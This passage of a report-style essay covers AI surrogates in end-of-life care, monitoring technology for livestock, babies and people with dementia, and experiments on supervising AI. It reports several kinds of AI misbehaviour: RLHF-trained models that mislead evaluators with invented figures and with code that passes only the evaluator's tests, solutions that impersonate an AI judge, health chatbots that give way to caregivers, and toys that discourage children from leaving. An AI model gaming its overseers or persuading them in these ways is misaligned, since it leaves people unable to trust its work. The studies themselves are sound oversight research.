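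If relatives partly guess from their own preferences, a computer prediction based on what most people want might be as accurate. In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

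Those scenarios were probably easier than average, since surrogates were right only 68% of the time across all the studies. Many of the scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether the wording was hopeful or gloomy. Still, a rule that used no information about the patient's character, family or religion did as well as the surrogates did.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, then use the patterns to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. A doctor might learn, for example, that 90% of people of the patient's age, sex and education would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's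 disease.

Starke and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor based on machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. One model used only demographic information, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added more personal information. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

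*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey wanted resuscitation. If the two samples were similar, the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than a program that always answered "yes".

The preferences recorded in the survey may also rest on misunderstanding. Only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated the chance that a 70-year-old given resuscitation outside hospital would survive to be discharged, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on their answers would reproduce the effects of that misunderstanding and be scored as accurate for doing so.

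Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose using a patient's own words to predict their treatment preferences. They describe a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might predict that she would refuse, because most young women like her would. The personalised version would start with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and train it further on material such as her emails, social media posts and medical records. It might predict that she would want the feeding to continue.

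Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on the records more often. People could also answer questions about treatment while they were still well, or play a game that made them trade longer life against less pain. The system would then estimate how sure the person was and how much they would want their family involved. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype.

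In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested simpler versions with general-purpose models. They used 50 artificial patients based on the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and effects on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy, but few families could produce a record of 28 similar decisions. With only five examples, GPT-4 was 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

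Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, let people train a proxy for themselves. Fifteen adults in Singapore described their values to a system based on GPT-4o, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios. After recording each decision, they saw what the system would have chosen for them and why, and gave it feedback. They agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

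But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and accepted the system's choice only after reading its reasons. The system had predicted 56 of the 75 original decisions, or 75%. The explanations may have helped people think more clearly, or they may just have persuaded them. Either way, a patient in a coma cannot read an explanation and change their mind, so 75% is the better guide to how such a proxy would perform. The personal training may also have added little. Someone who gave the most common answer to each scenario would have been right 53 times, although they would have needed to know those answers in advance.

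| Predictor | Test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 2,595 pairs, mostly decisions about life-saving treatment | 68% | Depends on how much patients agree |
| Shalowitz and colleagues' rule | The scenarios it could be applied to | 78.5% | 78.4% for surrogates |
| Starke and colleagues' models | Resuscitation, 1,811 people | Up to 70.6% | About 65% for always saying "yes" |
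| GPT-4, tested by Cheng and colleagues | Two treatments, 50 artificial patients | 70.5% | 50% for a coin toss |
| GPT-4o, tested by Sim and colleagues | Resuscitation, 15 people and five scenarios | 75% | 71% for the most common answer |

The accuracies are not directly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty. Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o might do better, but they cannot recover a preference that the patient never formed or never left any trace of.

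No hospital was using an AI surrogate as of October 2025, according to Ars Technica. Its article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes plans by the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad to test models on data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to answer. Those patients may differ from the ones who die or never regain capacity, for whom doctors most need a proxy. The eventual aim is for the models to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are.

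### Accuracy and authority

Some philosophers think that even a very accurate population-based predictor would fail to respect the patient. In their view, a decision made for a patient should rest on her own reasons, which don't include the fact that other women her age refuse tube feeding. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. Critics reply that a language model can't understand the reasons it imitates. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means, and that relatives have limitations too.

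*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question in substituted judgement, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Relatives also guess from general assumptions, so it seems inconsistent to reject statistics as evidence while accepting a son's hunch that "people her age don't want machines". The objection to statistics is stronger when a prediction is allowed to settle the matter.

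*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the personalised version is of little use. If a woman wrote clearly that she never wanted a feeding tube, her family could show the doctors what she wrote. If she left only holiday photos and shopping lists, a model would have little evidence of her wishes. But many people fall between these cases, leaving scattered remarks and past decisions that a tired family might not find or put together. A system that found these and showed them to the family could be useful even if its prediction was no better than theirs.

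Patients may also care who decides. A man might want his wife to choose for him even if a computer would guess his wishes correctly more often, because he trusts her or thinks the decision affects her too. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they prefer a surrogate or a predictor. Relatives also have views on this. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues subtitled their 2022 paper *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They ...".

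Biased data are a problem for any predictor, including one that scores well. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. This reflects both cultural differences in what people want and a history of mistrust. A model trained on such orders might predict that a Black patient wants every possible treatment, when the patient's real concern was that doctors would give up too soon. According to a BMJ blog post, researchers who considered building a predictor for a university hospital had to decide whether to train it on patients' recorded resuscitation status or on the status they would have wanted. Hospitals have plenty of data on recorded status, but a surrogate is supposed to supply what the patient would have wanted.

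Relatives can explain their decision, even if it turns out to be wrong, and doctors can question the explanation before acting on it. If a program gets the decision wrong, responsibility could fall on its developer, the hospital or the relative who followed its advice. Some of Sim's participants wanted a human to sign off on the system's decisions, and Shalowitz and colleagues' most cautious option also leaves the final decision with the family. This makes clear who is formally responsible, but the program may still strongly influence the decision. Sim's participants sometimes changed their minds about their own resuscitation after reading the system's reasons. A relative who is frightened and unsure what the patient wanted might be even easier to persuade.

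Caregivers can also influence a chatbot's advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested health chatbots in conversations where either a patient or a caregiver favoured a worse course of action. By the fifth turn, the chatbots had switched their advice in 44.7% of conversations with such caregivers, compared with 15.2% with neutral ones. The figures for patients were almost the same, at 45.3% and 14.5%. A chatbot that gives way this easily does little to protect a patient whose wishes the caregiver has misjudged. Unlike the helpers in facilitated communication, the caregiver would be speaking openly in their own name, but the chatbot's advice could look like an independent opinion.

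Hospitals could reduce both kinds of influence by borrowing a step from Sim's study. The relative would write down what they think the patient would want, and why, before seeing the program's prediction. The program would make its prediction from the patient's records without seeing what the relative wrote. If the two disagreed, the doctors would know to look for more evidence.

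## Systems in use on farms, in nurseries and in dementia care

Relatives and owners speak for the people and animals who live with these devices. They also choose the devices, so a manufacturer has to please them to make a sale.

| System | Who buys it | What the buyer counts as success | How the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robot | Farmer | Many milkings a day, few cows to fetch | By staying away until someone fetches her |
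| Virtual fence | Farmer | Animals inside the boundary, less labour | Only by crossing the boundary, which brings a shock |
| Pet tracker | Owner | A pet that is easy to find, early warning of illness | By scratching or shaking, if the owner notices |
| Infant vital-sign monitor | Parent | Reassurance | By crying or kicking it off |
| AI toy | Parent | Play and learning | By putting it down |
| Companion robot | Care home or relative | A calmer, more engaged resident | By ignoring it or pushing it away |
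| Location tracker | Relative or care provider | Finding a lost person quickly | By taking it off, unless it locks |

### Milking robots

In an ordinary milking parlour, people bring in the whole herd two or three times a day, including cows that are lying down. *Behavior of Cows in the Lying Area* argues for robots on the grounds that a resting cow can come later. When a cow walks into the robot's stall, the machine identifies her and, if she is due, milks her with a robotic arm. *Robotic milking*, a guide from New Zealand's dairy industry body, DairyNZ, describes this as letting cows choose when to be milked, and adds that it works best when feed motivates them.

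Farmers usually put concentrate, an energy-rich feed, in the milking robot's stall. They also arrange gates to give cows other reasons to enter. *Unlocking insights*, a literature review, describes free traffic, in which cows decide whether to visit the robot, and forced traffic, in which they must pass through it to get from the beds to the food. Many barns use something in between. In the "feed first" barn in *Time budgets of dairy cows in a cow-calf contact system*, cows walked freely to the silage, but a gate on the way out could direct them to the robot's waiting area instead of back to the beds. A "milk first" barn puts the robot before the food. *Behavioral Indicators of Heat Stress in Dairy Cows Under Subtropical Conditions* describes one with no feed in the robot, which had to rely on layout alone to bring the cows in.

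Some cows still don't come, and a worker has to fetch them. The number depends heavily on the gates. In a 2009 experiment with 85 cows, Alex Bach and colleagues recorded 2.2 milkings per cow per day with free traffic, 0.5 of them after fetching. With forced traffic, they recorded 2.5 milkings, 0.1 of them after fetching. The fetched share fell from about 23% to 4%, but the cows in the forced layout ate fewer, longer meals and did not give significantly more milk. A farmer who looked only at fetching might conclude that cows liked the forced layout better, when they came because they had no other way to reach their food.

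Robots also turn away cows that return too soon. In *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, cows that had to wait at least six hours between milkings averaged 2.13 milkings and 1.23 refused visits a day, so more than a third of their visits ended without milking. Cows that return this early probably want something other than milking. But a larger ration of concentrate hardly increased milkings (2.22 a day against 2.17), so whether there is any feed seems to matter more than how much.

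In earlier work, Prescott's group concluded that appetite was more likely than the wish to be milked to bring cows in reliably. Prescott (1998), in *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze*, tested the two motives separately by letting six high-yielding and six low-yielding cows choose five times a day whether to be milked.

A cow's voluntary visit to a milking robot is weak evidence of consent. Contingent consent requires a relevant alternative, which here would be the same feed, just as easy to reach, without the milking. A cow may also come because her udder is uncomfortably full, in which case her only alternative to the robot is discomfort. Staying away is better evidence that something is wrong, but the cause could be the robot, a dominant cow in the waiting area or a sore foot.

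The industry mostly treats cows staying away from the milking robot as an efficiency problem. *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* puts a robot's capacity at 150 to 180 milkings a day and recommends getting as close to that as possible. *Modeling the Adaptation of Dairy Cows to Automatic Milking Systems* uses 40,233 milkings of 796 young cows to develop an index of how well each cow adapts to the robot. The index could help a farmer notice a struggling cow, but it could also help the farmer decide which cow to cull.

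The evidence on how milking robots affect cows' welfare is mixed. Jacobs (2011), in *Dairy Cow Adaptation to and Interaction with an Automatic Milking System*, recorded stress behaviour in 77 cows as they moved from a parlour to a robot, and found that this behaviour fell quickly after the first day. On the farm in *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows*, the farmer reported that many cows kicked the new machines at first, and lameness did not fall, although the researchers had expected it to. By contrast, *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* found no severely lame cows on the most automated farms. Those farms also had automatic bedding and cleaned their alleys often, which probably explains more of the difference than the milking robots do.

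### Virtual fences

With a virtual fence, the farmer draws a boundary in an app and each animal wears a GPS collar. The collar plays a sound near the boundary and, if the animal keeps going, gives an electric pulse to the neck. The cattle collar made by the Norwegian company Nofence plays its tone for 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the animal's speed, and then delivers 0.2 joules over one second (Fuchs, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2024, *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing*). A European electric fence can deliver up to 5 joules, but in less than a hundredth of a second. Cattle can see an electric fence and avoid it, but they wear the collar all the time, so a fault can shock them anywhere.

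Farmers buy virtual fencing mainly to save labour and make their work more pleasant. Eastwood, Dela Rue and Hall (2026), in *Farmer experiences with virtual fencing*, interviewed 20 New Zealand dairy farmers who no longer had to round up cows before dawn or put up temporary fences. Some thought their cows were less lame because they could walk to milking at their own speed. Almost all of the farmers intended to keep the system, though they struggled to say what it earned them.

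Virtual fencing has spread fast. Dairy News Australia's *Virtual fencing legalised in NSW* (2025) reported that more than 200,000 cattle in New Zealand wore the collars, and that farmers used them to manage 23% of Tasmania's dairy cows. AgTechNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars* (2026) reported that Nofence alone had passed 200,000 collars by February 2026.

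Several trials have compared virtual and electric fences. Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing*, studied 64 steers for four weeks. Fuchs and colleagues followed 20 dairy cows for eight weeks. Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing*, followed 30 Swedish heifers for 110 days. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, tracked a herd of 171 beef cattle through 12 days of training, but without an electric-fence group.

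| Trial | Pulses with the virtual fence | Stress and growth compared with an electric fence |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 28% of warnings ended in a pulse | No difference in stress hormones in dung; lower weight gain in one of two cohorts |
| Fuchs and colleagues | 3 to 11 per cow in total; 0.2 per warning in week 1, none in week 8 | No difference in milk cortisol, milk yield or weight |
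| Liffen and colleagues | Fell over the trial, while warnings rose | Hair cortisol 60% higher; daily weight gain 24% lower |
| Pinto and colleagues | 1,544 pulses after 3,817 warnings, about nine pulses per animal | Not tested |

Most cattle learn to turn back at the sound. In Pinto's herd, the average share of warnings that did not lead to a shock rose from 50% on the first day to 83% on the last. But the sound works because of the shock. *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*, a 2026 review, describes the method as punishment and concludes that neither rewards nor unpleasant sounds without a shock appear to work.

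Nofence told Euronews that sound alone turns animals back in as many as 96% of boundary encounters (Min (2025), in *Sweden and Denmark will soon legalise virtual fencing*). That is plausible for trained animals, since the cows in Fuchs's trial, which wore Nofence collars, averaged 1.9 warnings and 0.1 electric pulses a day, meaning about 95% of warnings led to no pulse. But an animal can score well on this measure and still receive many pulses. Liffen and colleagues removed two heifers that had received at least five pulses in a day, the limit in the trial's ethical permit. One heard 619 warnings in a single day. If she received five pulses that day, sound alone would have turned her back 99% of the time.

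The removals also affect the stress results, because researchers collected hair at the end of the trial and so have no cortisol figures for the two heifers that had received the most pulses. The remaining heifers still had clearly higher cortisol than the control group (18.6 against 11.6 picograms per milligram), though Liffen and colleagues call it "slightly higher". Exercise and hair colour can also affect cortisol, and the researchers did not account for colour. The difference in weight gain is less reliable because the control group's electric fence lost power for two weeks and those heifers got into fresh grass.

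A stronger pulse does not seem to produce a stronger reaction within the range that one manufacturer uses. In *The behavioral response of dairy cows to different shock energies*, Verdon (2026) gave 40 untrained cows pulses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.45 joules, without knowing which cow had which setting. In two hours, the cows that met the fence received about seven pulses each. In 84% of cases they stopped or walked away at a normal pace. Their reactions did not differ significantly with the strength of the pulse but varied a good deal between cows. Verdon paused one cow's collar after she reacted violently. Some cows on ordinary farms were already receiving up to 0.45 joules before anyone had tested that level. The manufacturer, Halter, supplied the collars and data but had no part in the design or analysis.

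Herd averages can obscure how virtual fencing affects an animal that cannot learn the system. The UK Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) reports that two or three animals in a herd often receive 30 to 50% of the day's warnings. Some may be bold animals looking for better grass, but others may be slow learners, or low-ranking animals that herdmates push towards the boundary. An animal can also get a shock while standing still if its GPS position drifts by a few metres. The committee recommends another kind of enclosure for any animal that consistently fails to respond. This is the closest the system comes to letting an animal refuse, although the animal has to receive several shocks before anyone recognises the refusal.

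Regulators have mostly allowed virtual fences, with conditions. By January 2026 they were legal in all six of Australia's dairying states, according to *Virtual fencing and herding option now available to all dairy farmers* (Hancock, 2026). Victoria's rules, described in *Victoria Gives Virtual Fencing the Green Light* (Victorian Government, 2025), cover only cattle. Farmers must use an approved system, complete the manufacturer's training, check collars regularly and keep a physical fence around the property. In *Virtual Fencing*, the animal charity RSPCA NSW objected to legalisation in New South Wales and asked for a compulsory review after 12 to 18 months if it went ahead.

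Sweden banned virtual fencing in 2018 over welfare concerns but legalised it for cattle and sheep from January 2026. Denmark planned to legalise it for cattle. Irish Farmers Journal's *Virtual fencing on the rise in Europe* listed Germany and Switzerland among the countries that still prohibited it in 2025. British farmers already use it, and in September 2025 the minister Angela Eagle told Parliament that the government planned to revise its cattle welfare code in light of the committee's advice (Eagle (2025), in *Livestock*).

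### Pet trackers

In work presented in 2015, Lawson and colleagues found that many owners would trust a device over a vet. They used speculative design, which means showing people invented products to find out how they respond. The owners had therefore not used the collar they were judging, and might have become more sceptical with experience, such as after a false alarm.

Later research suggests that owners are selective about pet technology. Van der Linden, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 155 British dog owners for *On the role of technology in human-dog relationships* (2022). The owners were generally willing to use technology to clean up after the dog but not to walk it, and they disagreed about feeding, playing and training. Many feared that a device would take over their role and weaken their bond with the dog. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the survey covered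 using and automating devices rather than whose health advice to believe.

Trackers have become better at recognising what a dog is doing. Robert Chambers and colleagues (2021), who worked with the maker of the Whistle collar, trained software on videos of more than 2,500 dogs. It detected 95% of drinking and 87% of scratching, but only 31% of petting. When the system reported that a dog had eaten or drunk, owners confirmed it about 95% of the time. But owners could not confirm the events it missed, and many would not have been watching the dog at the time.

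An owner could use a scratching count to check for a skin problem, but the count is much less useful for finding out whether the collar itself itches, because the collar can't record how much the dog scratched before wearing it. Even millions of days of collar data lack that comparison, so a researcher would have to film the dog with and without the collar, which is cheap.

### Monitors and talking toys for young children

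Some parents put a sock or clip on a healthy baby to measure heart rate and blood oxygen during sleep. The baby can object by crying or kicking the device off, but can't know what it is for. In a 2017 study of about 47,500 babies who had worn the Owlet Smart Sock, 96% of the parents surveyed said they felt less anxious.

Parents can feel reassured by a monitor that doesn't work. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2018) compared two consumer monitors with hospital equipment on 30 babies in a Philadelphia hospital. The Owlet detected low oxygen, but inconsistently. The Baby Vida never detected it, and showed falsely low pulse rates in babies whose pulse was normal. A parent might have trusted the Baby Vida for months with no way to discover that it missed low oxygen, because most healthy babies never have an emergency.

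Even an accurate monitor can sound an alarm for a healthy baby. In a large American study published in 2001, about two in five healthy full-term babies had at least one pause in breathing or slow heartbeat that met the usual threshold for an alarm. Such alarms can send families to hospital for tests the baby doesn't need. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to use home monitors to prevent sudden infant death.

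The FDA warned Owlet in 2021 that its sock for monitoring babies was a medical device being sold without authorisation, and Owlet stopped selling it in the United States. The agency authorised a newer version, the Dream Sock, in 2023. In September 2025 it told parents not to use unauthorised vital-sign monitors, because nobody had shown they were safe or accurate. Authorisation is good evidence that a monitor measures what it is supposed to, but it doesn't show that babies who wear one are healthier.

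AI toys contain a chatbot that talks to the child. Researchers at the University of Cambridge published one of the first studies of such toys with under-fives in March 2026. They watched 14 children play with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio, and also consulted parents and people who work with young children. The toy often misheard children or talked over them, and it was poor at pretend play. When one child told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow its guidelines. The study was small and had no ordinary toy for comparison, but these failures are easy to see on video and are worrying even in so few children.

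A toddler can refuse a toy by putting it down. In its 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*, the US consumer group PIRG found that some AI toys discouraged this by expressing dismay or suggesting another activity when testers said they had to leave. A company that measures success by how long children play has a reason to keep that behaviour, and would count the extra minutes as enjoyment. PIRG also found that a toy bear called Kumma would say where to find knives and matches, and would discuss sex. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales but resumed them after a short safety review.

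Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates products for families, advised in January 2026 that children aged five and under should not have AI toys. The same month, the California senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill that would impose a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots. New European Union toy rules will require manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but not until August 2030.

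### A robot seal and location trackers

PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it. Care homes and relatives buy it for people with dementia, and it usually costs several thousand dollars. In the largest controlled trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned each home to PARO, to an identical seal with its robotic functions switched off, or to usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

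| Outcome | PARO compared with usual care | PARO compared with the switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at and talking to the seal | Not applicable | More |
| Pleasure, from video | More | No significant difference |
| Agitation, from video | Less | No significant difference |
| Agitation, from a standard questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Residents paid more attention to the working robot than to the switched-off seal, but it didn't make them measurably happier. Without the switched-off seal for comparison, the researchers might have credited the electronics with the whole improvement in mood. The agitation results depend on the measure. The videos covered short periods and the questionnaire covered a longer one, so PARO may have calmed people only briefly.

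A resident who dislikes PARO can ignore it or push it away, and a carer who notices can easily remove it. In a later analysis of the same trial, residents with severe agitation engaged with PARO less, so the researchers recommended it mainly for people with milder agitation.

Some companies sell GPS trackers for people with dementia with fasteners that only a carer can open, because wearers take them off and a confused person outdoors on a winter night can die. But someone may remove a tracker because the strap hurts, because it looks like a prison tag or because they don't remember what it is, and a lock prevents carers from finding out which. Some families hide the tracker in a shoe instead, which is more comfortable, but the wearer doesn't object because they don't know it is there.

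Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues (2015) observed people with dementia or intellectual disabilities in Dutch residential homes that used surveillance technology. Some residents had more room to walk around, though they sometimes got lost. Others resisted the technology because they felt stigmatised, disliked being watched or missed having staff with them. Residents may gain freedom if trackers replace locked doors but lose company if trackers replace staff, and the location data would look the same in both cases.

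There is less evidence that such technology helps people stay at home. Robert Howard and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in England to receive either a full package of assistive technology, which could include location devices, or a basic one with items such as smoke alarms and pendant alarms. Over two years, the full package did not significantly delay the move into a care home. The trial tested packages chosen for each person, so a tracker could still help someone who often gets lost.

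### What daily use reveals and hides

Experiments often end before rare problems appear. In the Swedish trial, all the heifers left their virtual paddock together three times and stayed out for hours, but only in the last of three grazing periods. Liffen and colleagues suspect that wild animals or dogs had frightened them. Farmers in Eastwood's study found that when they used virtual fences to move whole herds, cows could wander through an open gateway and get stuck behind a fence while the rest walked on, so somebody had to close the gates first.

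Daily use also shows what people will do with their own money and time. A farmer who keeps paying for collars after two years almost certainly finds them useful. But Eastwood and colleagues interviewed only farmers who were still using the system, and a farmer who had stopped using it might have described the cows differently. Renewals are also no evidence of how the cows feel about the collars, because the farmer decides whether to renew.

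The users who cope worst tend to drop out of the records of working systems. A cow that will not enter the robot may go to slaughter, and a baby who keeps kicking off a sensor sock stops producing data. The average for those who remain can then improve even if no individual is better off. Suppose 100 cattle wear collars, and 90 receive one pulse a week while the other ten receive 20. If the farmer moves those ten to another field, the average falls from 2.9 to one, although nothing has changed for the other 90.

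Most ordinary users also have no comparison group. A farm or care company that introduces a system in stages could cheaply create one by choosing at random which sites get it first, then comparing them with the sites still waiting. It would need to follow every animal or resident from the start, including those it later took off the system, and record why they came off. Victoria already requires record keeping and reporting as a condition of approving virtual fences, so it could ask how many animals farmers had to take off the system.

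## Experiments on checking AI work that people cannot judge alone

Farm and pet technology has to please its buyers, and much AI training similarly rewards models for answers that people rate highly. When raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, training rewards answers that look right to them. Researchers have tested several ways to help such raters, mostly on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

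### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. First, people score or compare a sample of a model's answers. Because human ratings are too slow and expensive to use throughout training, developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

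Developers want correct answers, but this process directly raises only the predicted ratings. If raters tend to trust answers that contain statistics, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, and the original model can score higher by adding statistics, true or false. Getting a higher score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this does to human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

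| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat ratings | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In another, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The model's program from before the training had passed 58.3% and was easier to read, so its error was easier to find.

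In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the story. The model being trained could not learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by being persuasive. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

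The original experiment is still good evidence that people judge badly when a model has learned to persuade them, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

A newer experiment without those faults found reward hacking, though it used an AI judge instead of human raters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solution. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, but its approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Many people would notice fake approval written into a solution, but the other tricks, such as authoritative language and skipped steps, might well work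 on them too.

### Sandwiching

To test whether a method helps people supervise a model, researchers need a task that those people cannot do alone but that someone else can mark. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the result.

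For example, people without medical training could try to get sound advice from a model trained on both good research and debunked claims. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. Doctors would then check the advice to see whether the method had worked or had only made the non-experts confident.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. It used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no experts were needed to judge the results. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants simply chatted with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They did about 10 percentage points better than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points better than they had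 without it.

The results come from only four people and 100 questions per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group of five because that person had done much better alone than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions). This fits the design, which requires non-experts, but excluding high scorers with a test before the experiment would have been fairer. Someone chatting with one assistant also has to think of the right questions, and a second AI could help by raising objections.

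### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

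In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic version, each person chose between two claims, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

One of their topics was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks that no supersonic airliner ever flew is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. In a debate about this, the debater with the false claim might point out that Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. The opponent might reply that Concorde carried passengers from 1976 but was not allowed to fly at supersonic speed over American land. If the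 first debater then said that Concorde was a government project that never made commercial sense, the opponent could answer that airlines sold tickets for it until 2003.

The judge can see that an airliner can be unprofitable and that a research programme would be unlikely to sell tickets. A judge who heard only the first debater would have learned a true fact about Boeing but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

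Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic version of debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overstate, because the judges in that group started below 50% and random guessing after the debate would also have raised their accuracy on average. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

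Another group of judges gives better evidence that debate helps. These judges also read debates, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed their answers with others. That increase was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, but random guessing would rarely produce 63% in a group of that size. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues instead combined separate answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left about a third of the group decisions wrong.

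AI judges benefited less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Forcing a panel of three to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Several copies of a judge therefore do not provide the same protection as several independent judges.

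Earlier debate experiments had produced larger gains, partly because the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), only the debaters had read the story they were debating. They could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
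|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate when two debaters argued opposite sides, because the extra skill helped the honest debater more, but less accurate when a single consultant argued unopposed.

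But genuine quotations from a hidden story are unusually good evidence. In 2024, another team, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The judge's difficulty in those tasks is following the reasoning, so a second argument that is just as hard to follow may not help.

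### When one critique is enough

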